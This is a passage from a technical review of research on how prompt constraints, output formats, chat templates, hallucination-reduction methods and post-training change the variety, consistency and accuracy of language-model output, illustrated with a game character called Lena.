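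GPT-5.2's stories lasted longest, but only 42% of them lasted 20 turns. Kimi-K2.5's stories lasted fewer than three turns on average. Contradicted facts were the most common fault, occurring in 40% to 68% of stories, depending on the model.

Lasting longer didn't mean completing more of the story. GPT-5.2 lasted an average of 32.9 turns and completed 9.9% of the planned plot, whereas DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 15.4% in 15.9 turns. A narrator can avoid contradictions by making little happen, just as a suspect can avoid them by answering "I don't remember", so a low error rate can accompany a dull story or an uninformative suspect.

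Ma and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini with a cooperative player and with HiAgent, a system that gives the model an organized memory of earlier events.

| Version of GPT-4o-mini | Average turns | Contradicted a fact | Broke a plot rule | Ignored the player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult player | 22.2 | 60% | 26% | 13% |
| Difficult player, with HiAgent | 30.1 | 59% | 4% | 38% |
| Cooperative player | 46.1 | 56% | 9% | 18% |

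With HiAgent, the narrator broke fewer plot rules but ignored the player more often, which looks like a clear trade-off. Longer stories explain only part of this increase, because the rate per 100 turns also rose, from about 0.6 to 1.3. Ma and colleagues suggest that the memory system summarizes the player's actions and loses their details. If so, relevance fell because of the summaries and not because of consistency itself.

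Cooperative play roughly doubled the length of the average story, so the number of turns matters when comparing how often the narrator ignored the player. The narrator ignored the cooperative player in more of the stories, but the rate per 100 turns fell from about 0.6 to 0.4. No story achieved all of its required plot goals.

### Characters who talk instead of acting

Staying in character can make a model worse at its task. Developers competing in the Commonsense Persona-Grounded Dialogue Challenge 2025 had to build game characters that could hold a conversation and also call the game's functions, for example to look up an item or a quest. *Talk Less, Call Right* (Ruangtanusak, Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul, 2025) describes characters that talked too much and called functions too rarely. In a sample of 13 turns, GPT-4o-mini missed a needed function call six times, and in five of these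 it spoke in character instead of making the call first. When a player asked to join a quest, one character replied, "Great! You are accepted," without calling any function.

The team then wrote strict rules requiring the character to call a matching function before speaking, make no more than one call per turn and use the exact field names.

| Prompt | Task score | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|
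| Starting prompt | 0.442 | 0.597 |
| Improved description of the role | 0.448 | 0.617 |
| Strict rules | 0.531 | 0.611 |

Compared with the improved role description, the strict rules raised the task score by 0.083 and lowered the conversation score by only 0.006. This is the best evidence here that tight prompts can help a character who gives out quests. However, Ruangtanusak and colleagues didn't measure variation, so the characters may have become more repetitive. The rules mostly controlled when to call a function, which restricts a character less than rules about what it can say.

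*Deflanderization for Game Dialogue* (Buakhaw, Kerdthaisong and colleagues, 2025) describes entries to the same competition that used a prompt to discourage excessive role-play. Fans use "Flanderization" to mean reducing a character to one exaggerated trait. The entries came second in the task-oriented track and in the combined track for prompted models. The rankings compare whole systems, so they don't show how much this prompt contributed.

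### What players preferred

Players may accept some inconsistency in exchange for freer conversation. *Open-Ended NPC Dialogue Favors Casual Players* (Ploug, Rimer and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of dialogue in a custom role-playing game with 64 participants. One version used a fixed script. In the others, a language model rephrased the dialogue, shared control in a hybrid design, or held a fully open conversation. All four versions had the same game world, story and challenges (Rimer, Ploug and colleagues, 2025, *Talking to NPCs*).

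Players had significantly longer conversations with the fully open characters and were more engaged overall, especially casual players. In the survey, they described the open dialogue as immersive and natural. Players of the detective game similarly commented that the loosely prompted version was livelier.

Players may talk longer because they enjoy a character or because they need more questions to get a useful answer. The engagement results suggest that enjoyment is the more likely reason. But neither conversation length nor engagement measures whether the open characters contradicted the story, and first-time players might not notice if they did.

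*Quest of Aivengarde* (2026) reports the same preference in a fuller account of the game. It also has 64 participants and builds on the earlier pilot, so it probably isn't an independent replication. It proposes a framework for combining the dialogue systems, which is based on the assumption that designers may want different amounts of control in different parts of a game. This is close to Figueiredo and Elumeze's idea of matching prompts to roles.

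### Does the effect of a constraint depend on the role?

Testing this requires at least two roles, each with a loose and a tight prompt. For any score, the researcher calculates:

Interaction = (suspect, tight − suspect, loose) − (quest-giver, tight − quest-giver, loose)

If tight prompts lower the variation of both roles by 0.4, the interaction is 0, meaning the role doesn't change the prompts' effect. If they lower the suspect's variation by 0.4 and leave the quest-giver's unchanged, the interaction is −0.4. Researchers would have to estimate the interaction for variation, relevance and hallucination, with several characters in each role.

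None of these studies makes that comparison, although some show that an effect can depend on something other than the character's role. In Wu and colleagues' English results, reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's performance from 13.5 to 17.0 for established characters but lowered it from 13.4 to 10.5 for invented ones. The detective game is claimed to show a similar pattern, in which one change helps some characters and harms others, but there the change was a constraint and the characters differed in their roles. Ploug and colleagues varied how much freedom the dialogue system had and report that the effect depended on the type of player.

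Common research practices help explain the gap. Mian and colleagues found structured output in 33 of 42 papers on game characters, and rules or other limits on output in 29. Yet 16 papers had no baseline, so they couldn't show what a constraint did even for one role. The review also found that researchers rarely measure hallucination or long-term consistency, although 26 papers named hallucination and factual inconsistency as an open problem and 19 named the consistency of long-term memory.

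Another 19 papers compared a full system with versions that lacked some of its parts. If those systems include several characters, researchers could look for an interaction by reporting the results for each role separately.

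## Do format requests and added constraints narrow output in general?

Format requests often narrow output, but how much depends on the format and the model. When Parikh asked 44 models to reply in JSON, different models' answers became more alike, but each model repeated itself only slightly more. Chat templates, which mark the turns of a conversation, reduced variation within single models far more than JSON did. The evidence on increasing the number of constraints is weaker because the main study didn't compare several answers to the same prompt. Some formats, especially elaborate ones, also make answers less accurate, and the effect is greater in weaker models.

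### Asking 44 models for JSON

Software often needs a model's answer in a format it can parse. A game might need Lena's reply as JSON, with one field for her line and another for her mood, so that it can pick a facial expression. Parikh tested whether requesting a format changes the answer itself. The test had 30 prompts like "Name a tree" and one that said only "Pick a word". Each model answered every prompt four times in plain chat and four times in each of five formats. Almost any tree or word was acceptable, so wrong answers could add little to the variation.

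Under JSON, mean surprisal fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits, which means that the other models gave the same answer about 16% more often, on a geometric average. On "Pick a word", the share of the most common answer, "serendipity", rose from 41% to 64%, and the number of different words across all models fell from 52 to 36.

Asking for JSON mostly made the most common plain-chat answers even more common. The top answer stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories. It changed in the other three, where the top plain-chat answer was only weakly favored. For example, "ant" made up 43% of insect answers in plain chat, while "butterfly" made up 60% under JSON.

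The other formats had different effects. XML and YAML also label data, and the last format put the answer in square brackets.

| Reply format | Change in mean surprisal | "Serendipity" on "Pick a word" | Variation within a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | – | 41% | 0.42 |
| JSON | −0.22 | 64% | 0.39 |
| XML | −0.23 | 59% | 0.40 |
| YAML | −0.09 (not significant) | 65% | 0.42 |
| CSV | −0.09 (not significant) | 52% | 0.43 |
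| Square brackets | +0.13 | 41% | 0.43 |

Developers train models to answer in JSON and XML when the models use software tools, so Parikh suspects that post-training causes most of the effect. But YAML concentrated the answers to "Pick a word" as much as JSON did, which suggests that models also learned something about structured data from raw text. Parikh has not settled on an explanation for the brackets. The study used only one wording per format, which is a weakness because layout alone changed the leaks so much in Zhang's experiments.

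Developers can also enforce a format through constrained decoding, in which software blocks every token that would break the format. This narrowed output only slightly more than the request alone. On the 36 models that supported it, mean surprisal was 1.79 bits in plain chat, 1.56 when the prompt asked for JSON and 1.53 when the software also enforced it.

Each model's own variation, the kind that matters for Lena, fell much less. The within-model score dropped from 0.42 to 0.39, which means that four samples per prompt gave about 1.6 different answers instead of about 1.7. Some models lost more. DeepSeek-V3.2's score fell from 0.56 to 0.42, and its surprisal halved from 2.63 to 1.32 bits. Surprisal changed significantly in only six models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, and all six became more conventional.

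A format request can also change a model's answer without making its output more or less varied. In 20 tries, Claude Fable 5 never named cerulean as a color in plain chat but always did in JSON. Parikh resampled 144 habits in which a model kept giving an answer other than the common favorite, and found that JSON significantly changed 53% of them. A designer who tests Lena in plain chat but releases her in JSON may therefore release a somewhat different character.

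### Chat templates

Chat software normally wraps a user's message in a template before passing it to the model. Special markers in the template show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the model's reply should start. Parikh's plain-chat prompts went through ordinary chat services, so they probably had templates too.

Yun and colleagues compared the full template with a bare instruction on nine tasks, using five small open models. When they asked for 1,024 random news items, the bare instruction produced stories on topics including sports, health and politics, but the template produced mostly science stories. The table shows embedding distance for the six tasks where they measured it, averaged here over the five models.

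| Task | Full template | Bare instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Write a sentence from given words (CommonGen) | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Explain something simply (ELI5) | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Answer a search question (Natural Questions) | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Write a story from a premise (WritingPrompts) | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Continue a short story (ROCStory) | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Finish a short story (Story Cloze) | 0.24 | 0.40 |

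Across the nine tasks, the bare instruction gave more variation in 41 of the 45 comparisons. The four exceptions were Llama 3 8B on CommonGen, Tulu 3 8B on travel recommendations, and Qwen2.5 7B on news and book recommendations. The effect within single models is much larger than the one Parikh found for JSON, although the measures and tasks differ.

To find out which part of the template was responsible, Yun and colleagues tried four versions of the prompt:

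- the full template
- the same layout with meaningless markers in place of the real ones
- no markers, only the plain words "user" and "assistant"
- the bare instruction

Changing the markers increased variation only modestly. The plain role labels allowed more variation than either kind of marker, but much less than the bare instruction. A conversational layout therefore seems enough to narrow the answers, even when the model has never seen the particular markers.

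The narrowing begins early in the answer. Yun and colleagues measured the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities over the first 50 tokens of its answers to 128 instructions. Entropy was lower with the template, and they argue that the model commits too soon to one kind of answer. This limits the rest of the answer, since a story that always opens the same way has fewer ways to continue.

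Raising the temperature increased variation less with the template than without it. Asking the model to be creative had mixed results. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, this request raised the entropy of news topics from 0.32 to 1.58, close to the 1.68 for the bare instruction. On ROCStory, it raised the embedding distance only from 0.20 to 0.23, compared with 0.38 for the bare instruction. On book recommendations, it cut the entropy from 2.15 to 0.95.

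### Was the extra variation any good?

Some of the extra variation may have come from errors, because a model trained with a template may respond badly without one. Yun and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3.2 3B on example conversations, once with chat templates and once with bare instructions.

| Test | Trained with template, used with template | Trained with template, used without | Trained and used without |
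|---|---|---|---|
| School math (GSM8K) | 39% | 24% | 44% |
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 31% | 16% | 31% |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 16% | 30% | 13% |
| Factual questions (WebQuestions) | 3% | 9% | 8% |

For a model trained with the template, removing it hurt math and instruction-following but improved code and factual answers. The template also gave better results on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general requests, when a second model picked the best of up to 32 answers. Removing the template should have helped here, because more varied answers give the second model more to choose from. Since it didn't, many of the extra answers were probably worse.

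The last column suggests that the damage to math and instruction-following came from a mismatch between training and use. A model trained and tested without a template did at least as well as the templated model on both, and its output was more varied on eight of the nine diversity tasks. Its gain in variation over the templated model was about 80% of the mismatched model's gain on WritingPrompts, but less than a third on ROCStory and Story Cloze. Some of the mismatched model's gain on those short-story tasks may therefore also have come from the mismatch.

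A designer who uses a commercial model usually can't remove its template, so Lena may lose some of her variation before anyone writes a rule about her.

### From 7 to 39 constraints

Templates and formats control how an answer looks, but rules about its content could narrow it in a different way, especially as they accumulate. *CS4* (Atmakuru, Nainani and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 100 story ideas. For each idea, GPT-4 wrote 39 constraints on matters such as plot and style, and also wrote a basic story without access to them. Six models with 7 billion parameters were then asked to revise that story to satisfy 7, 15, 23, 31 or all 39 constraints in about 500 words. GPT-3.5 judged the results in most of the tests.

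As the number of constraints rose from 7 to 39, the share that the stories satisfied fell by about 35% for LLaMA-2 and 20% for Gemma. The total number satisfied can still rise a lot. For example, a model that met all 7 constraints might meet 65% of 39, which is about 25.

The trade-off between satisfying constraints and staying coherent also differed between models. As the number of constraints rose from 7 to 23, LLaMA-2's stories stayed about as coherent, but the share of constraints they satisfied fell by 25%. Another model could instead include every required event without connecting them. Atmakuru and colleagues therefore multiplied coherence by the share of constraints satisfied to get one quality score. The scores for 7 constraints below are calculated from their published scores for 39 constraints and the drop in score from 7 to 39.

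| Model | Quality at 7 constraints | Quality at 39 constraints | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.63 | 0.48 | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 0.47 | 33% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.67 | 0.37 | 44% |
| OLMo 7B, base model | 0.38 | 0.20 | 48% |
| OLMo 7B, trained on example answers | 0.55 | 0.33 | 40% |
| OLMo 7B, also trained on preferences | 0.71 | 0.37 | 48% |

Every model got worse as constraints were added. Atmakuru and colleagues treat a small absolute drop as a sign of creativity, and by that measure the OLMo base model ranks second. But its drop was small only because its score started low, and it lost almost half of that score. Training OLMo on preferences raised quality by 0.16 at 7 constraints but by only 0.04 at 39. Atmakuru and colleagues suggest that this training helps a model pick good stories it already remembers, which is of little use when no remembered story fits all the constraints.

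Variation hardly changed for most of the models as the list of constraints grew, although LLaMA-2's vocabulary became less diverse. Atmakuru and colleagues think two effects may cancel out. A longer list leaves fewer stories in the training data to draw on, but it also gives the model more ways to choose and combine the constraints it satisfies.

However, this result is little evidence about the kind of variation that matters for Lena. Each model wrote only one story per prompt, so there were no repeated answers to compare. The measures were distinct n-grams and the model's uncertainty about its own words, and either could stay the same while the plots converged. We expect plots to converge when every story starts from the same draft and has to include the same events. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, later used CS4 with newer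 models and generated everything three times, but they averaged the scores from the three runs and didn't measure how much the stories differed.

*Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (2025) found that the diversity of generated images fell quickly as prompts grew longer and then leveled off, possibly because later details overlapped with earlier ones. If text behaves the same way, the first few facts about Lena would reduce variation the most, and adding rules to an already detailed prompt, as the detective-game experiment did, would have only a small effect.

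The content of constraints may matter more than their number. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 samples of each. A prompt with strict layout rules, such as no titles or colons, reduced diversity. A prompt that gave the model a highly creative persona drew high-quality and varied responses from capable models, even though it also added instructions. All ten prompts required JSON, so the experiment doesn't show what removing that requirement would do.

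Their figures also show why studies need several answers to each prompt. The choice of prompt explained 36% of the variation in originality but only 4% of the variation in the number of ideas. Random differences between answers from the same model to the same prompt explained 11% of the variation in originality and 34% of the variation in the number of ideas. A study that takes one answer per prompt could easily mistake these random differences for an effect of the prompt.

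### The dispute over format and accuracy

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that requiring a format often makes models less accurate on reasoning tasks. The paper compared free text with JSON on GSM8K's math problems, once letting the model choose the JSON fields and once specifying them. Some loss of variation might still be worth accepting where a format makes the model more accurate.

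| Model | Free text | JSON, any fields | JSON, specified fields | JSON replies with parsing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.03% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% | 60.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% | 22.8% |

Tam and colleagues argue that parsing errors, where software cannot read the reply, were not the main cause of the lower scores. This is convincing for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which lost 27 points with almost no such errors. But parsing errors could account for nearly the whole loss for Claude 3 Haiku and most of it for Llama 3 8B.

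The order of the fields caused another problem. One task was to join the last letters of several names. In JSON mode, a setting that makes the model produce valid JSON, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put its answer before its reasoning. A model writes from beginning to end, so reasoning that comes after the answer can't improve it. On classification tasks, however, such as choosing one of 49 diseases from a patient's profile, JSON mode did about as well as free text or better. Tam and colleagues suggest that restricting the possible answers prevents some mistakes.

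Kurt rejected their conclusion in *Say What You Mean*. Kurt works for .txt, a company that specializes in structured generation, and so has a commercial interest in the question. Kurt mainly objected that the prompts for free text and JSON were different. In the last-letter task, one JSON-mode prompt included the instruction to "use the tool" but didn't describe the tool, the fields or even JSON. Kurt wrote new prompts for Llama 3 8B, and enforcing the structure then raised accuracy slightly on all three reasoning tasks, from 77% to 78% on GSM8K, from 73% to 77% on last letters and from 41% to 44% on tracking shuffled objects.

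The improvements are small. Four percentage points on the 150-question last-letter test is six questions. Kurt's prompt for that test asked for JSON in both conditions, and only the second condition enforced it. The result is therefore evidence that enforcing JSON does no harm once a good prompt has asked for it. It doesn't show that asking for JSON is harmless, which was a large part of what Tam and colleagues had tested. Kurt's JSON prompt did beat a free-text prompt, which scored about 65%, but Kurt had rewritten other parts of the prompt as well as the format.

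Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, found major flaws in the original study and called the rebuttal compelling, but still concluded that structured output can reduce performance.

### The request or the enforcement?

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. They gave ten models math, science and logic problems and compared free text with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, with and without enforcement. For the six open-weight models, accuracy was significantly lower than with free text in 72 of 144 comparisons and significantly higher in four.

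Most of the loss in accuracy came from requesting a format. With the same prompt, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing the format lowered it by another 1.6. This agrees with Parikh's result for variation and helps explain why Kurt found no harm from enforcement. Adding examples and a description of the format left most of the loss in place, which weakens Kurt's argument that better prompts solve the problem.

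Shorter reasoning may partly explain the loss. The formatted answers were shorter than the free ones 71% of the time, and correct answers were most likely to become wrong when the length changed a lot in either direction. When Lee and colleagues let the models answer freely and reformat the answer in a second step, most of the loss disappeared.

Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or nothing when the prompt asked for a format. GPT-5.4 nano gained 13.5 points on logic puzzles in JSON. But enforcing formats other than JSON hurt its performance badly. Its math score fell by 59 points under enforced XML because it filled the fields with placeholder text instead of working out the answer.

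The effect also appears in open-ended writing. Asking for LaTeX, a markup language for documents, lowered the judged quality of writing by about 5 to 16 points across five models. The markup might have lowered the scores, so Lee and colleagues removed it and scored the text again. The results were much the same, which suggests that the writing itself had become worse.

### Simple and elaborate formats

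A format with two fields demands less than one with ten. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, used a long JSON format that required the known values, the approach, and each step with a check. To separate the format from the extra instructions, Fan also wrote a free-text prompt that asked for the same details. These are the results on hard competition math:

| Model | Short free-text prompt | Detailed free-text prompt | Same details in JSON |
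|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The detailed instructions alone lowered the two weaker models' accuracy by eight or nine points, and the JSON format lowered it by a further 19 to 28. On easier math, JSON changed no model's accuracy by more than 4 points. Fan concludes that a format does harm when a model has little capacity to spare, and notes that another 2026 study found that format had no effect in 43 of 48 scenarios.

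One weakness of that explanation is that Haiku and Sonnet were almost equally accurate on the short prompt, so by that measure they had the same capacity to spare. Haiku also lost nothing in Lee and colleagues' math test, where the JSON had only two fields, one for reasoning and one for the answer. It probably did worse in Fan's test because the format was longer, since much of its loss came from reaching the limit on output length before it had finished. That limit cannot fully explain the loss for GPT-4o-mini, which was still 28 points when Fan raised the limit fourfold.

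Enforcement seems to matter more for very small models. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on simple reasoning tasks. Both conditions asked for JSON, and one also enforced it. Enforcement raised the share of valid replies from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of replies that were both valid and correct, as a program would need, changed little, from 12.0% to 11.0%. One of the three models, SmolLM2, became more accurate under enforcement because it had done so badly without it.

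*SO-Bench* (2025), a test of models that read images, found a milder version of the same conflict in larger models. With the format enforced, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini followed it slightly better, but the values they put in the fields tended to be less accurate.

Ray's clearest example is a calendar task in which a model with 1.5 billion parameters turned meeting requests into JSON. Every reply was valid in both conditions, but enforcement reduced the share of correct ones from 91.5% to 48.0%. Of the 104 failures, 102 had only the duration wrong, such as 180 minutes instead of the 30 requested. This pattern looks more like a fault in how the model handled one field than a general loss of ability. Software that checks only the format would miss all of these errors.

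## When errors are removed, what happens to variation and relevance?

Removing errors can lower variation, raise it or leave it about the same, depending on the method. Three techniques for reducing hallucination had small effects on creativity scores, in different directions, but the experiment didn't test whether they reduced hallucination. Post-training improved the Olmo 3 models' answers and removed more than 60% of their variation. On most tasks with checkable answers, over half of the lost variation was among correct answers. A model that can decline to answer makes fewer errors, but it also withholds answers it would have got right.

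### Three methods for reducing hallucination

Banerjee and colleagues tested Chain of Verification, Decoding by Contrasting Layers and retrieval on five models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters.

Chain of Verification (CoVe) makes a model check its own draft. For a false alibi from Lena, it might work like this:

1. The model drafts an answer: "I was at my sister's, playing tennis."
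2. It writes questions that test the draft, such as "What was Lena playing at her sister's?"
3. It answers those questions and lists the corrections needed. The case file mentions cards.
4. It writes the final answer: "I was at my sister's, playing cards."

Decoding by Contrasting Layers (DoLa) changes how a language model chooses each word. The model processes text through a stack of layers, and software can read a next-word prediction from a middle layer as well as from the last one. At each step, DoLa finds the earlier layer whose prediction differs most from the final one. It then divides each word's final probability by its earlier probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. This favors words that gained probability between the two layers. DoLa also excludes any word whose final probability is less than a tenth of the top word's.

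The first row of this table repeats the earlier example of Lena's card game. The earlier layer's probabilities are invented.

| | Cards | Rummy | Whist | Tennis (false) | Chance that two samples differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% | 0.57 |
| Earlier layer | 20% | 25% | 40% | 15% | – |
| Final divided by earlier | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | excluded | – |
| After DoLa | 70.6% | 23.5% | 5.9% | 0% | 0.44 |

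DoLa removes the error here, but it also makes "whist" rarer, only because the earlier layer had given it a relatively high probability. The formula doesn't always reduce variation. If the earlier layer had given "cards" 40%, "rummy" 12.5% and "whist" 20%, DoLa would have raised variation to 0.59.

For retrieval, Banerjee and colleagues built an index of coding tutorials, software documentation, code repositories and programming solutions. The software compared each problem's embedding with those of the stored passages and added the three closest passages to the prompt.

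### Small effects on creativity

The main test was NeoCoder, 199 programming problems that forbid an increasing number of techniques, up to five. Its divergent creativity score is the average share of techniques in a model's program that appear in none of the roughly 30 human solutions to the same problem. For stories, Banerjee and colleagues used CS4 prompts and a distinct n-gram score. They didn't test retrieval on stories, because an invented story has no obvious set of documents to search.

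The table shows the change in divergent creativity compared with the same model without the method. The ranges cover different numbers of constraints.

| Model | CoVe, code | DoLa, code | Retrieval, code | CoVe, stories | DoLa, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | up to +12.5% | −2.5% to −1% | −3% to +1.5% | +5% to +8% | down to −8% |
| Llama 8B | +2% to +4% | −1% to −0.5% | down to −5% | +5% to +8% | −3% to −2% |
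| Mistral 7B | −3% to +2% | −2.5% to +3% | −2.5% to +2.5% | about +2% | −3% to −2% |
| Qwen-Coder 7B | +2% to +4% | −1% to −0.5% | −0.5% to +1.5% | not tested | not tested |

On code, Llama 70B lost up to 1% with DoLa and gained up to 3% with retrieval.

Banerjee and colleagues conclude that CoVe raises divergent creativity, DoLa lowers it and retrieval has almost no effect. The evidence for CoVe is fairly consistent, except for Mistral's code. The evidence for DoLa is weaker. On code, most of DoLa's effects were no larger than the changes that Banerjee and colleagues treat as no effect for retrieval, and each result averages only three runs. DoLa's clearest effect was on Llama 1B's stories.

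Neither score measures how much a model's answers to one prompt differ from each other. A model could write the same unusual program every time and still score highly on NeoCoder. The formula also counts techniques in programs that don't work, so a strange mistake can raise the score.

It isn't clear why CoVe helped. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that asking questions leads the model to consider alternatives, as it can with people, but they didn't test the steps separately. CoVe also gives the model a second attempt at the task, and simply asking it to rewrite its draft might have helped as much.

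They suspect that retrieval found little of use because the programming problems were told as short stories, while the index held technical tutorials. But Lena's case file contains answers to many questions a player would ask, so this result is weak evidence of how retrieval would affect her.

### Did the three methods remove any errors?

*Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, by Banerjee and colleagues, reports no hallucination rate for either the programs or the stories. The closest measure is "convergent creativity". For code, this is the share of programs that pass every test and avoid the forbidden techniques. For stories, it is CS4's combined score for coherence and constraints satisfied. All three methods left convergent creativity almost unchanged.

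Other researchers developed these methods to make models more factual, and the methods may well do so on factual questions, but they may not reduce errors in a program or an invented story. The experiment therefore measures a side effect of each method, and it cannot show how much creativity a model loses for each error removed. For example, DoLa could have made stories less varied without making them more accurate.

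A follow-up experiment gives some evidence that correctness and creativity can change independently. Banerjee and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model would write a program with unusual techniques. They used only correct programs so that the probes wouldn't just learn to recognize nonsense. The early layers predicted creativity best, and DoLa works by subtracting an earlier layer's prediction.

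They then modified DoLa to add, at each word, the predictions of the five layers most closely linked to creativity and subtract those of the five least linked, all at half weight. Divergent creativity rose in Llama and Qwen-Coder, and convergent creativity did not fall. They tested only Llama 8B on stories.

The choice of layers seems to matter. Probes helped Qwen-Coder when they were trained on its own programs, but not when they were trained on Llama's. However, the gain on code was measured against ordinary DoLa, so part of it may only have reversed DoLa's own effect.

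### How Olmo 3 lost its variation

Post-training changes a model far more than these methods do. Karouzos and colleagues followed 13 versions of Olmo 3 through training and gave each one 15 tasks, with 16 answers to every prompt. Two of the model's three lines went through the same stages:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one.
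- Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own answers and rewards those that pass a check, such as having the right solution to a math problem.

The third line, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's embedding distance, averaged over the tasks.

| Line | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variation left |
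|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues link the difference between Think and Instruct to their training data. Two other models wrote all of Think's 2.3 million example answers, while Instruct learned from a wider range of sources. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison is confounded because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, which had already lost most of its variation. Instruct's 38% loss is therefore what remained after a partial recovery. The recovery shows that more fine-tuning can increase variation, but not whether the broader data or the retraining itself was responsible.

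RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variation but improved much less. On the GSM8K math problems, its versions were right 50% to 61% of the time, compared with 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think.

### Better stories that resemble each other

Stories show the conflict most clearly. An LLM judge compared each version's stories with the base model's.

| Version | Embedding distance | Wins against the base model |
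|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.540 | – |
| RL-Zero with general rewards | 0.523 | 53.6% |
| Instruct after fine-tuning | 0.276 | 93.1% |
| Instruct after DPO | 0.225 | 96.9% |
| Instruct, finished | 0.202 | 97.3% |
| Think, finished | 0.199 | 97.3% |

Fine-tuning brought most of the improvement. Instruct's last two stages added only about four percentage points to its win rate and removed more than a quarter of its remaining variation. The stories may have improved more than the win rate shows, since a win rate already above 90% has little room to rise.

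The judge read one pair of stories at a time, so it couldn't detect that a model's 16 stories resembled each other. Any preference it had for typical text could also have helped the finished models. The judge compared overall quality, so the results don't show how often the stories contradicted themselves or their prompts.

Higher quality doesn't always mean less variation. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts to summarize, Instruct's summaries beat the reference summaries 78% of the time, while Think's did so only 38% of the time. Instruct's summaries were also more varied, with an embedding distance of 0.207 compared with 0.161 for Think's.

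### Turning off visible reasoning

Think's written reasoning could plausibly make all 16 answers more alike. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section so that the model answered immediately. They conclude that this restored no variation and that training had reduced variation in the model itself. Their results support this conclusion for most tasks, but not for summaries.

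| Task | Distance with reasoning | Distance without | Wins with reasoning | Wins without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38% | 13% |
| News (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98% | 50% |
| BBC articles (XSum) | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96% | 74% |
| Average of the other 12 tasks | 0.118 | 0.118 | – | – |

On the Reddit posts, turning off the reasoning restored about 84% of the variation that Think had lost. The summaries also became much worse, so at least some of the restored variation probably came from bad summaries. Karouzos and colleagues didn't measure variation among good summaries alone, which would have shown how much remained without the bad ones.

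Accuracy fell on six of the eight other tasks that had right answers. On GSM8K it dropped from 93% to 75%, with no gain in variation. Accuracy rose slightly on TruthfulQA and from 16% to 28% on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, where variation fell a little. The trade-off was most favorable for stories, where the distance rose from 0.199 to 0.245 and the win rate against the base model fell only from 97% to 93%. A designer might accept that trade-off for Lena, but it restores only a small part of the variation that training removed.

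### Removed errors or real narrowing?

Some of the lost variation consisted of wrong answers, whose loss is not a drawback. Karouzos and colleagues separated this part from the loss of variation among correct answers. The table shows the results of applying their method to the finished Instruct model, using their published distances. MBPP and HumanEval are sets of programming tasks.

| Task | All answers, base → Instruct | Correct answers, base → Instruct | Share of the loss among correct answers |
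|---|---|---|---|
| Format instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| School math (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Code (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| Code (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

These shares differ from those Karouzos and colleagues state in their text, which are 83.4% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for math, 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval. The largest gap is for MBPP, where removed errors account for the other 38% of Instruct's loss, so Karouzos and colleagues may have reported the wrong part. For the finished Think model, the same calculation gives 95% on IFEval and 65% on MBPP.

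How much of the lost variation came from errors depends on the task. On HumanEval, the base model rarely wrote working code, so nearly all of its variation came from failed programs. On IFEval, most of the loss of variation remained after failed responses were excluded.

A false or irrelevant answer can still obey a format instruction and so count as correct on IFEval. Some of the apparent narrowing among correct answers in the IFEval result may therefore be the loss of bad answers that passed the test.

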